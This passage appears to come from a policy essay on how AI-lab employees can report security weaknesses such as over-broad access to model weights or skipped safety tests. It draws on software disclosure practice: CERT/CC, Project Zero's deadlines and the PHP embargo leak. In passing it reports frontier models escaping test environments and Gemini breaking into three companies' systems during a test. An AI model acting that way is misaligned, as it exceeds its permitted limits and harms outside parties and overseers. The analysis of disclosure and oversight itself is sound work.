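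Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists bug bounty programmes run through HackerOne, which offers mediation, and a form for reporting security flaws. An outsider who disagrees with Anthropic about a flaw may therefore be able to ask HackerOne to mediate, while an employee who disagrees about a safety test has to persuade one of the company's own officers.

AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to promise publicly to monitor and review its channel. When AIWI wrote, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published full policies. Statistics on how many warnings a lab receives, and what it does about them, would help show whether the five ignored warnings in the example above are typical.

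Reporting internally may also be risky. AIWI cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In 2021, 75% of its successful whistleblower cases involved someone who had reported internally first, and such people accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

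(95 / 75) ÷ (5 / 25) = 6.3.

They don't describe the same group, so this is only a rough indication. Part of the difference is to be expected, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

### Who outside the lab will take a warning

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, test advanced models, largely in cooperation with the developers. Their staff could judge whether a lab's safety test was too weak, but neither institute appears to have a procedure for warnings from employees. An institute that relies on a lab for access may also hesitate to act on a complaint about it. The US center has had trouble with continuity as well. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its director left after three months.

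The European Commission's AI Office comes closer. In November 2025 it opened an online tool where people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The Act requires companies to test the most capable models and protect them adequately against theft and attack, so a warning about poorly protected model weights or a skipped test could qualify. The office can also demand documents that an employee would be afraid to copy. But it is a regulator that decides whether companies have broken the law. It doesn't negotiate a repair date for the employee or promise to publish the warning when that date passes.

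In the United States, OpenAI tells employees in its policy that they are free to contact Congress, the SEC or the California attorney general's hotline, among others. These bodies have power over companies, but most look for violations of particular laws, and a lab that breaks a voluntary safety promise may not have broken any law.

Gold Eagle sounds more like a coordinator. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 as a clearinghouse for the growing number of software flaws that AI models find. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says it screens reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that participation is voluntary and that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle.

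SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the government can't use Gold Eagle to order companies to fix flaws. No coordinator can. The article also notes that when the initiative launched, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

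The main limitation for an insider is that Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities. An employee could perhaps report a flaw in software that the lab uses. But a list showing that 800 people can copy the weights is not a software vulnerability, and neither is a manager's decision to cancel a test. The clearinghouse would have no patch to distribute in either case.

The website FLARE-AI takes a wider range of reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes its form, which turns an AI flaw or incident into a standard report much like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. The user can have the report sent to AI developers, government agencies or the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. The recipient can then coordinate a repair among the affected vendors. Like that proposal, the form works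 better for reporting a way past a model's filters than for warning about permissions, because the recipient would have to ask the lab to confirm such a warning.

Non-profits such as AIWI advise the insider instead. AIWI can put employees in touch with lawyers and support groups, and it recommends seeing a lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It also runs a service called Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An employee might ask whether it is normal for hundreds of people to have access to a company's most valuable files. The answer could keep an employee who is mistaken from making a damaging complaint, or give one who is right more confidence.

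Through these services AIWI helps the insider decide what to do, but it doesn't take the warning to the lab. Some labs might not welcome AIWI if it tried. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, by contrast, discussed AIWI's criticisms with it.

AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. Reporters do part of a coordinator's work when they check documents, protect their source and ask the company for comment, which gives the company a little notice before publication. After Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' complaints, the company announced its "next internal security sprint". The word "next" implies earlier sprints, so the article may have affected only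 the timing of the announcement.

AIWI says that anonymous disclosures have had consequences, including a police raid on xAI's offices in France and a change to one of Meta's internal policies. But a newspaper doesn't have to wait until a lab has fixed a weakness before publishing, and an editor may not realise which detail would help a thief.

No organisation seems to do for insiders everything that CERT/CC does for finders of software flaws. Various people and bodies do parts of it.

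| Task | In software | For an insider warning |
|---|---|---|
| Check the report | CERT/CC | Independent experts, without confidential details, or a regulator if a law applies |
| Shield the finder | CERT/CC, by leaving out the name | Anonymous reporting lines, lawyers, journalists |
| Keep the clock | CERT/CC or the finder | Nobody except the insider |
| Inform other vendors | CERT/CC | Nobody, unless the lab does it |

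The most serious gap is probably that no outside party holds the lab to a deadline, since a lab may not believe one set by a lone employee. A coordinator that handled many warnings would be more credible. It might also notice when several people at the same lab had independently reported the same weakness, which would be stronger evidence than a single report.

Such a coordinator would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at several AI labs, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It would also struggle to check most warnings about access or testing without the lab's cooperation, and labs might refuse to cooperate with an organisation that encourages their staff to contact it.

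### Weaknesses that several labs share

Some warnings matter beyond the lab where the employee works. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped and attacked outside systems. Lau and colleagues describe how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners had left a test environment connected to the internet.

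Workplace chat has been another common weak point. The 2023 hacker got into OpenAI's Slack channels, and Hacktron could have done the same in 2026. That October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of their models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records. An early warning about either problem at one lab would have been useful to the others.

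When several vendors share a software flaw, CERT/CC can contact each one privately. Some industries also have information-sharing centres, where companies that run critical infrastructure exchange warnings about attacks and flaws. CERT/CC says these centres already help coordinate repairs.

Anthropic proposed a similar "responsible disclosure process" for AI in its 2023 statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. Developers would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic said it was piloting the process with other labs and would share what it learned with them and with governments. The statement doesn't name a coordinator or set deadlines, and Anthropic admitted that best practice was still unclear.

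O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and then proposed a fuller scheme in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They use "dual-use capabilities" to mean abilities that pose serious risks but may also help defenders, such as finding flaws in computer systems. Anyone who discovers such an ability in a model, such as one of the lab's own testers, a contractor or an outside researcher, would tell the developer and a coordinator, preferably one inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to "defenders", who may be government agencies, other AI companies or, for a biological risk, firms that make DNA to order.

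In one of their examples, a lab discovers during training that a new model can break into critical infrastructure. The lab reports this. CISA confirms it and alerts the White House's security staff. The lab protects the model more tightly, then helps agencies use it to find and repair weak points. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

The scheme works only if, for long enough, dangerous people either don't know the capability exists or can't access a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that this could fail if model weights are stolen or internal permissions are badly set. A lab's weak security could therefore defeat the scheme, but the scheme collects reports about what models can do and doesn't cover how well labs guard them.

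Insider warnings would also put more strain on the coordinator. An employee who reports a skipped test is accusing the lab, whereas a lab that reports an alarming capability is describing its own product and may even look responsible for doing so. O'Brien and colleagues leave room for separate whistleblower routes but don't design one. They identify two gaps that would also affect insiders: there is no clear way to settle a disagreement between a company and its contracted testers over how serious a finding is, and there are no deadlines for reporting.

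Under one proposal, the coordinator would have technical expertise, good relations with both sides, independence and very strong security. It is hard to find one organization with all four. The labs may not trust a government body, and an industry body can hardly be independent of the companies that fund it.

Their proposal would have strengthened the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Gold Eagle now has roughly the structure they wanted, but it covers flaws in software. Lau and colleagues describe a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 to create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. The House also passed a defence bill that includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections, but the programme would belong to the Pentagon.

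The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell how much its members would share through it. Companies worried about losing trade secrets and breaking antitrust law, and labs outside the Forum might not use it to share information. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is more definite than Anthropic's pilot, but little is public about what the members have told one another.

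The member companies also decide what to share. A lab whose executives have just told an employee that better monitoring must wait is unlikely to warn its competitors about the same problem. The employee could write to another lab's security team directly, but would then be giving confidential information to a competitor. The Forum could instead accept warnings from its members' employees and pass them on without naming the lab. All its members would have to agree to this, including any that would rather not receive their own employees' warnings this way.

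## Disclosure deadlines and the reasons to publish sooner

Anyone who receives a private report can ignore it if doing so has no consequences. People who find software vulnerabilities therefore give the vendor a public disclosure deadline, and over the past 25 years they have tried several different lengths.

### The main clocks

The three best-known disclosure deadlines range from 45 to 120 days. CERT/CC announced its 45-day deadline in 2000. Google Project Zero chose 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, has long allowed 120. None of these deadlines seems to be based on a measurement of how long a good repair takes. Project Zero says only that it tried to make its deadline ambitious, fair and achievable.

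Under the rule Project Zero adopted in 2021, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. It published on day 50 if the fix came on day 20, and on day 115 if the fix came on day 85. If there was no fix by day 90, it published that day, unless the vendor had committed to releasing one within the next 14 days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days. The flat 90 days that Help Net Security reported in 2026 seem to leave no separate month for installation.

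A lab that repairs its own servers doesn't need that month, since its customers have nothing to install.

### Why vendors believe a fixed date

The alternative is to negotiate a date for each flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) treats the timeline as something for the open-source maintainer and the reporter to agree on. It advises maintainers to promise only what they can deliver, since meeting a two-week deadline is better than missing one set for "tomorrow". Negotiation works well when the maintainer is a volunteer who intends to fix the flaw but has a day job.

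An agreed publication date works badly with a vendor that would rather not fix the flaw. When the date arrives, the finder can publish the unfixed flaw, which may hurt users, or give the vendor another month. If the finder considers only that flaw, another month often seems kinder. The vendor knows this, so it can miss the date and ask for more time.

A finder with a fixed rule has a reason to refuse, because other vendors are watching. Suppose that publishing one unfixed flaw does harm *h*, and that vendors' belief in the deadline prevents harm *g* on each of the *N* flaws the finder will report later. If a single concession destroyed that belief, the finder should publish whenever

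*N* × *g* > *h*.

If *h* is 100 and *g* is 1, both invented values, the finder needs more than 100 future reports to make publication worthwhile. Project Zero has averaged about 190 reports a year, so it would pass 100 in a little over six months. An employee who will only ever give one warning has no future reports, so *N* is zero.

In practice, one concession doesn't destroy a reputation for enforcing deadlines. Project Zero lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases. Three flaws that attackers were already using were given about 100 days instead of the seven the rule allowed. Project Zero publishes the list, so a vendor can see how unlikely it is to get an extension. Having one rule also helps Google, which competes with many of the companies it reports to, because giving one competitor an extension and refusing another would look like favouritism.

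Project Zero also has a firm rule of publishing the details straight away when a vendor says a report is invalid or that it won't fix the flaw. It reasons that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy, and it says vendors now assess its reports more carefully as a result. Similarly, a lab that answers a warning with "working as intended" can't easily claim that describing the problem would be dangerous. The employee can make that point to an executive or a regulator, but it is a poor reason to publish a map of who can reach the model weights, because the lab may be wrong about the danger.

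### Whether deadlines speed repair

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested how publishing a flaw affects when vendors patch it in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch would do so at any given moment. That chance rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level once the flaw became public.

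For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of its patches would arrive within about 69 days. If the chance were 2.5%, half would arrive within about 27 days.

The four researchers also found that vendors moved faster on severe flaws, and more slowly when somebody other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. The second result should worry a lone employee, because it suggests that how vendors respond depends partly on who publishes.

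The study was not an experiment, so publication may not have caused the faster fixes. People may be quicker to publish flaws that attackers have started to use, and vendors would hurry to fix those anyway. The study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to prompt a fix beforehand.

Project Zero's record is better evidence about the threat of publication. By 29 July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Since 13 February 2015, when it began offering the 14-day extension, vendors had fixed 96.9% in time.

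"In time" includes the extension, though. Of the 1,927 flaws in that later period, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension, and missed both deadlines for 60. Of the 204 older flaws (the total minus the later period), Project Zero published 35 (17%) unpatched. The share still unpatched at day 90 hardly changed, at 15.5% in the later period, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the two extra weeks. Vendors may also take longer when they know they can have 104 days.

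These figures don't show what would have happened without a deadline. The best comparison is with Google's past, when it let vendors choose the disclosure date and many fixes took more than six months. Project Zero also says one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name either vendor, and they may have improved for other reasons.

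Project Zero also says that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. To that extent, a deadline gets one flaw fixed sooner by delaying work on others. Engineers at a lab might likewise put off a more serious weakness to fix one with a deadline. An employee who sets a deadline should therefore ask what the lab will postpone to meet it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI labs fix their own systems faster under a deadline, but labs do sometimes stay quiet without one. In September 2026 Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such incidents on his blog, notes that Google had known since July and disclosed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said they didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had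 stopped once it identified the companies as real. That may be a reasonable view of a minor incident, but Google doesn't let other companies decide whether their own flaws warrant disclosure.

### Microsoft's complaint about Google

On 11 January 2015, Google published details of a Windows flaw when its 90-day deadline expired, two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix in its monthly update. Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment (Tech Brew, *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*).

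Microsoft had a good point about those two days. It releases fixes on a regular schedule so that companies can plan to test and install them, and publishing the flaw on a Sunday could hardly make a finished patch arrive sooner. Google argued that Microsoft had known the date for three months, and that a vendor given two extra days may ask for two weeks next time.

About a month later Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension. It explains that an update due two days after a deadline had caused awkwardness, and that a clearly defined extension was a fair compromise. A vendor qualifies only if it commits to releasing the fix within those 14 days. Google thus allowed more time but kept control of the deadline, since any vendor can work out in advance whether it will get the extension.

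Hardware makers could object that their repairs are harder. Project Zero accepts that old designs and processes can slow them down badly, but it still applies the same deadline and decides the rare exceptions case by case. A lab could make a similar argument about rebuilding the tools that 800 employees use. Ninety days may be too short for that, but an employee could ask what the lab can finish in that time.

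### How embargoes end early

The largest exception Google has made was for Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in processors that let a program read data it shouldn't be able to see. The embargo ran for 216 days. Chip makers, cloud companies and operating system developers all had to prepare changes, and they planned to publish together on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making large, unexplained changes. Press reports followed, and the companies published on 3 January instead.

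A leak can also bring a release forward within hours when fewer people are involved. In August 2026 several teams reported a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that let an attacker take over a server. The project planned to release fixes on 22 October. According to the PHP Foundation's account, which Willison quotes, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. No technical details had leaked. The project issued a warning at 19:30 and moved the release to a day earlier.

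Two organisations inside the embargo then made things worse. At about 20:00 Calif, one of the security firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others write exploits. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that a researcher also posted what he claimed were full details and two working examples. At 07:41 the next morning Chainguard, which had received the patch early to prepare, released software containing the fix. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) says this was more than six hours before the agreed time, and that the PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard for letting attackers study the fix before most users could install it.

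Wiz, another of the finders, published a timeline that confirms the dates of its report and of the release but doesn't mention a leak. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the self-employed consultant behind one of the first posts confirms the leak and apologises. He says his contact had told him there was no embargo, which she had heard from her own contact. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several researchers, released the fix to everyone and told the group immediately.

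None of these people seems to have wanted to help attackers. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that embargoes of this kind aren't legally binding and depend on everyone involved showing restraint. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of accidentally revealing it, the chance of a leak rises from about 5% with five people to 39% with 50. Partly because of this risk, Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with affected third parties.

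The damage from the PHP leak was smaller than people feared. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the leak there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The exploit was hard to use against real websites, and some organisations had taken their sites offline, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian agency that was publishing advice about the flaw. Earlier break-ins may still come to light.

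An employee's secret could leak in the same ways, and fixing a broad weakness can also alert people who might exploit it. A lab can't remove 740 people's access to the model weights without their noticing. If one of them works for a foreign intelligence service, that person will learn from the announcement that they have to copy the files soon. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* gives a similar warning about software, where attackers can test what an early protection blocks and work out the flaw. A lab should therefore add alarms and limits on copying before it tells staff that their access will end.

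### The argument over shorter embargoes

An embargo is worth less if other people are about to find the same flaw. *PHPの重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, gives an example. Calif reported the main PHP flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Wiz reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI reported a further one in September. All of them had help from AI models.

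Several months earlier, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, had raised the question on the oss-security mailing list. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes his opening message of 28 April. Stanley described an unending flood of reports from people searching code with language models. He was tempted to assume that any flaw found by a model would be easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that maintainers were pasting secret reports into public AI services, whose operators might train new models on them.

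In a follow-up, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) explained that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. Their coordinators were so busy that they were accidentally breaking embargoes before the companies that distribute the software had enough warning. If reports were public from the start, more people could help repair the flaws.

Stanley also passed on his colleagues' arguments for keeping the existing system. Some AI companies promise not to train on business customers' data. New information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. And searching with a model takes time and money, so the claim that anyone could find the flaw may mean little more than that anyone with enough resources can find anything. Stanley didn't fully trust the first two arguments. He decided to keep embargoes but go on telling colleagues to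 avoid them unless they were necessary.

The six-month figure is a weak defence in any case, because a second finder doesn't need a model that has seen the first report. The same model searching the same code may be enough. A public patch can reveal a flaw even faster. Willison describes how Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a security patch publicly for discussion, and within about ten minutes somebody was testing his website for the flaw. Work on such a patch normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later.

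The main argument against shorter embargoes is that maintainers need time to fix flaws. Anthropic says it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and knew of patches for 629. Many of those reports were recent, so the low figure doesn't mean that maintainers missed their deadlines. But a maintainer with 40 reports to read in a month can't fix the flaws faster just because the deadline is halved. Some fixes also need careful design. PHP's developers had noticed signs of the main flaw in 2024, and argued about how to repair it without breaking existing programs.

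PHP's experience doesn't quite support the claim in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) that AI has made the usual 90-day window pointless. The embargo lasted 70 days from the first reports before it leaked, although several teams had found the flaws. But the developers had left the problem unresolved for two years when no outsider had shown them an attack, and made it their top priority only after the reports of 11 August. The PHP Foundation called the delay a structural failure and is changing its procedures so that a majority can decide when the developers disagree.

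Both arguments apply less to a lab. Outsiders are less likely to rediscover its weaknesses, and a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't claim to lack money, as a project with one full-time employee can. If it says it lacks the engineers to fix a weakness in its own security, it has usually chosen to have them work on something else. The PHP case is more relevant for its two years of delay, when everyone who needed to know knew but nobody had set a deadline.

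### The labs' rules when they are the finder

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models to search other people's software, so both have had to decide how long to wait.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes the company's approach as "intentionally developer-friendly". OpenAI leaves timelines open by default because it expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that may take longer to fix properly. Under its outbound policy, it doesn't commit to strict publication dates and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent.

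The policy then lists reasons OpenAI may publish anyway, such as credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, a vendor that can't be reached or doesn't respond, or a legal duty to disclose. OpenAI may also publish if the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", or if disclosure is essential to protect people's safety or the public interest. OpenAI can also depart from the policy at its own discretion.

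Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is closer to Project Zero's system. The table compares Project Zero's 2021 rule with the two labs' policies.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | 90 days | 90 days | No set time |
| Extension | 14 days, if a fix is coming | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | Not needed |
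| Flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days if critical, perhaps 7 more | May publish |
| Vendor doesn't reply | Publishes at the deadline | Tries a coordinator after 30 days, publishes at the deadline | May publish |
| After a fix | 30 days | Usually 45 days before full details | Usually waits for consent |

Anthropic's figures come from the March 2026 version of its policy. The company normally accepts a maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, unless there is credible evidence of an attack.

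A published deadline is credible only if the finder has a record of keeping it. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings about three weeks after the ledger launched. Ten findings were still undisclosed after 90 days, and another 168 would reach that mark within a month. Anthropic's policy allows several kinds of delay, so each may have had a good reason, but outsiders couldn't tell what it was. Project Zero, by contrast, labels every flaw it publishes after a missed deadline, and uses a different label if the vendor got the extra two weeks.

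An employee could fairly quote these policies to the lab that wrote them. If OpenAI thinks a finder may go public when a vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, its executives should at least be able to explain how diligently they have responded to a warning about monitoring. The comparison is limited because an employee owes OpenAI a duty of secrecy that OpenAI usually doesn't owe a vendor. But OpenAI's listed reasons for publishing sooner concern the danger to other people, which doesn't depend on who found the flaw.

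### A permission error

Suppose an employee notices that all 3,000 staff at a lab can open a folder holding a complete copy of the lab's newest model. Somebody chose the wrong setting when moving files. The employee hasn't opened the folder but can see the setting.

| Day | What the lab should have done | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Received the location and the date the employee saw the setting | |
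| 1 | Closed the folder and preserved the access records | Tell the head of security and an executive |
| 3 | Checked other folders for the same mistake | Tell the board |
| 7 | Searched the records for signs of copying | Tell a regulator or other outside authority |
| 30 | Given staff a short account of the error | Ask to publish one |

This timetable is much shorter than the usual software deadlines, but the lab should be able to keep to it. OpenAI repaired a more complicated flaw within about 14 hours of Hacktron's report. The lab doesn't need to test the change on millions of customers' computers, and if it locks out someone who needed the files, it can restore that person's access the same afternoon.

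The search on day 7 matters as much as the repair, because closing the folder doesn't remove a copy that somebody made last week. The employee probably can't see the access records, so they will have to ask for a clear answer about whether anyone checked them.

### Too many people with access

The broad weakness in the earlier example, where 800 people can copy the weights and only 40 need to, will take more than 30 days to fix. Suppose the lab agrees to cut the number of people who can copy the weights to 60 within nine months.

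If the only deadline is nine months away, the employee won't know until then whether the lab has done anything, and the lab has little reason to start. Managers may sincerely intend to begin after the next model release, and then after the one following it. The lab can also make the weights safer long before it finishes securing them, but with a single deadline it doesn't have to.

| By day | Step | How to check it |
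|---|---|---|
| 14 | Count everyone who can copy the weights and agree on a target | A dated list of permissions |
| 30 | Add an alarm for large copies and require a second person's approval | An authorised test that should set off the alarm |
| 90 | Remove people who haven't used their access in three months, leaving 300 | A new list |
| 180 | Move most researchers to an interface that doesn't let them copy the files, leaving 120 who can | A new list and a search for forgotten copies |
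| 270 | Reduce the number to 60 | An outside assessor's attempt to extract the weights |

The numbers in the next calculation are invented. As before, let the risk of theft start at 2% a month. Suppose that the alarm and approvals reduce it to 1.5% after the first month, the cuts at day 90 to 1%, and the new interface at day 180 to 0.5%. The chance of getting through nine months without a theft is then

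0.98 × 0.985² × 0.99³ × 0.995³ = 0.909,

so the total risk is 9.1%. If the lab makes every change on the last day, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%. The lab has kept its promise in both cases, but the dated steps avoid nearly half of the risk.

Interim deadlines also give the employee an early warning. If the lab can't produce a list of permissions by day 14, it is unlikely to rebuild its research tools by day 180. A missed deadline needs a response that the employee would actually carry out. Publishing the details usually isn't one, since it could help a thief while the weakness remains. A better response is to tell one more person with authority over the lab each time, and to reserve a public notice without details for a long delay. Project Zero already publishes a similar notice within about a week of each report, as Willis explains, but an employee has more reason to hold it back.

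The lab may have good reasons to move a date. For example, it might find that the new interface slows research so much that people have started making their own copies, which would be worse than the original problem. An employee can allow for this by borrowing Project Zero's condition for an extension. The lab gets more time if it has completed the earlier steps, explains the delay and commits to a new date.

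The natural deadline for running a skipped safety test is the release of the model. If an employee gives the lab 90 days to run the test, the lab may release the model on day 40.

### Reasons to go public early

People who find software flaws generally stop waiting to publish when attackers start using a flaw or when its details leak. PHP's security team reserved the right to release its fixes early in either case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. By then, secrecy has lost most of its value, and users who know about the danger can disconnect a server even if no patch exists.

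If somebody is copying a lab's model weights, the public can't disconnect anything to stop the theft, and a newspaper article might only prompt the thief to hurry. The employee should tell the lab's security team at once, and the authorities if the team does nothing. Publishing early makes more sense if the weakness exposes customers' conversations, because customers can delete them. It also makes more sense if the lab has released a model without a test it had promised, because people using that model can stop relying on it for anything dangerous.

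A leak removes much of the argument for silence only if it reveals details of the weakness, rather than just its existence. The early posts about PHP contained two catalogue numbers and some wrong information. Calif and Chainguard did more harm than those posts when they reacted to the news. If a journalist reports that a lab has "serious problems with its weights", an employee who confirms the story and adds which system is affected may make the same mistake.

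If a second employee independently notices the same open folder, a spy among the staff may have noticed it too, so the lab should close it that day. That doesn't necessarily mean the public needs to know. The two employees can report the problem together, which makes the warning more convincing and harder to dismiss as one person's grudge.

An employee's most common reason to publish before the deadline will probably be that the lab has flatly refused to act. Project Zero would publish at once in that case, but it assumes that the details give attackers little help, which isn't safe to assume when the warning is about model weights. The details of a skipped test are less dangerous, and waiting for the deadline achieves little once the lab has refused.

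### The anonymous employee's threat

Anonymity ought to make a threat to publish more believable in one respect, because someone the lab can't identify has less to lose by publishing. But the lab may not believe that the writer works there at all, and the details that would prove it may also reveal who wrote the message. If 12 people attended a meeting and the message describes what the manager said, the lab has 12 suspects. Publication would narrow the list further, so the writer has a strong reason not to follow through, and the lab can guess this.

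The timetables above also require somebody who can talk to the lab and check the results. An anonymous employee can write from a separate account, but can't attend the test of a new alarm or demand to see the permissions list. Looking up the permissions again on day 90 may leave a trace in the records, and is impossible if the employee has resigned or been dismissed by then. An anonymous message that says "fix this by 1 March or I will publish" can also look like blackmail, the same objection Dorothy Denning raised when rain forest puppy asked vendors for compensation. The employee can make this less likely by asking only for the repair, and by saying that the report will go to a regulator or a board member, who is entitled to hear about it.

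Anthropic's ledger suggests a way to prove the date of a warning without revealing its content. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a fixed-length string of characters that a program calculates from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the text can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. An employee could publish the hash of a report on day 0 and, if necessary, release the report itself on day 90. The employee would first need to add a long random string to the report, because otherwise the lab could try likely wordings until one matched the hash. The hash would prove that the warning existed by day 0, but not that it was true or that the employee would ever publish it.

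The employee can make publication more likely by giving the decision to someone with less to lose. A lawyer or a reporter could hold the report, with instructions to publish it on a certain date unless the lab has completed the next step. The lab would then have to persuade someone it doesn't employ. But that person needs to understand which details are dangerous, and the employee must be able to stop publication if the lab fixes the weakness the day before the deadline.

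## What to publish and what to hold back

Anyone who holds an employee's report, whether a lawyer, a reporter or the employee, has to decide which parts are safe to publish. People who find software flaws face the same decision, and usually release their findings in stages.

### The layers of a software disclosure

| Layer | Content | Usual release |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone has reported a flaw | With the fix, or within days under some newer policies |
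| Product | The vendor and the affected product | At the same time |
| Severity | How much damage an attack could do | With the fix, sometimes earlier |
| Mechanism | How the flaw works | With the fix or some weeks later, or at the deadline if there is no fix |
| Exploit | A working attack | Last, and often never |

Finders don't all follow this order. Hacktron lists unfixed flaws by product and severity, while Project Zero names the product and leaves out the severity. Most of the danger comes from revealing how a flaw works, because that lets someone start building an attack without first having to find the flaw, as they would if they knew only that the product had a severe one.

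The layers also overlap. An attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that there is a flaw in Windows, because Windows is enormous, but the name of a small program that does one job may be most of what an attacker needs.

### Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began releasing the first two layers early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the date when the 90-day deadline expires. It calls the trial Reporting Transparency. The trial covers flaws reported since 1 June 2025, and Big Sleep, a project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, is taking part. This is one entry from the list that Google Project Zero updated on 3 November 2026:

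| Reference | Reported to | Product | Date reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PZ-571913702 | AMD | Radeon | 9 October 2026 | 7 January 2027 |

Radeon is AMD's brand of graphics processors. A reader of this entry can't tell whether the flaw is in a chip or in the software that drives it, or whether it is serious.

The trial is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier finishing a fix and those companies adding it to what they ship. A phone maker that sees an entry about its chip supplier can ask about the fix months before the details come out.

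One obvious objection is that a notice also shows attackers where to look. Willis expects more public attention on unfixed bugs at first, but says Project Zero will release nothing that it believes would materially help anyone find them. A single entry does seem unlikely to help much, since attackers already assume that graphics software has flaws. A long list may be more useful to them. On 3 November, 25 of the 44 open entries concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files. Herr and colleagues found that some bounty hunters follow well-known researchers to promising software, and attackers could use the list in the same way. AI models have also made it easier to follow up a hint.

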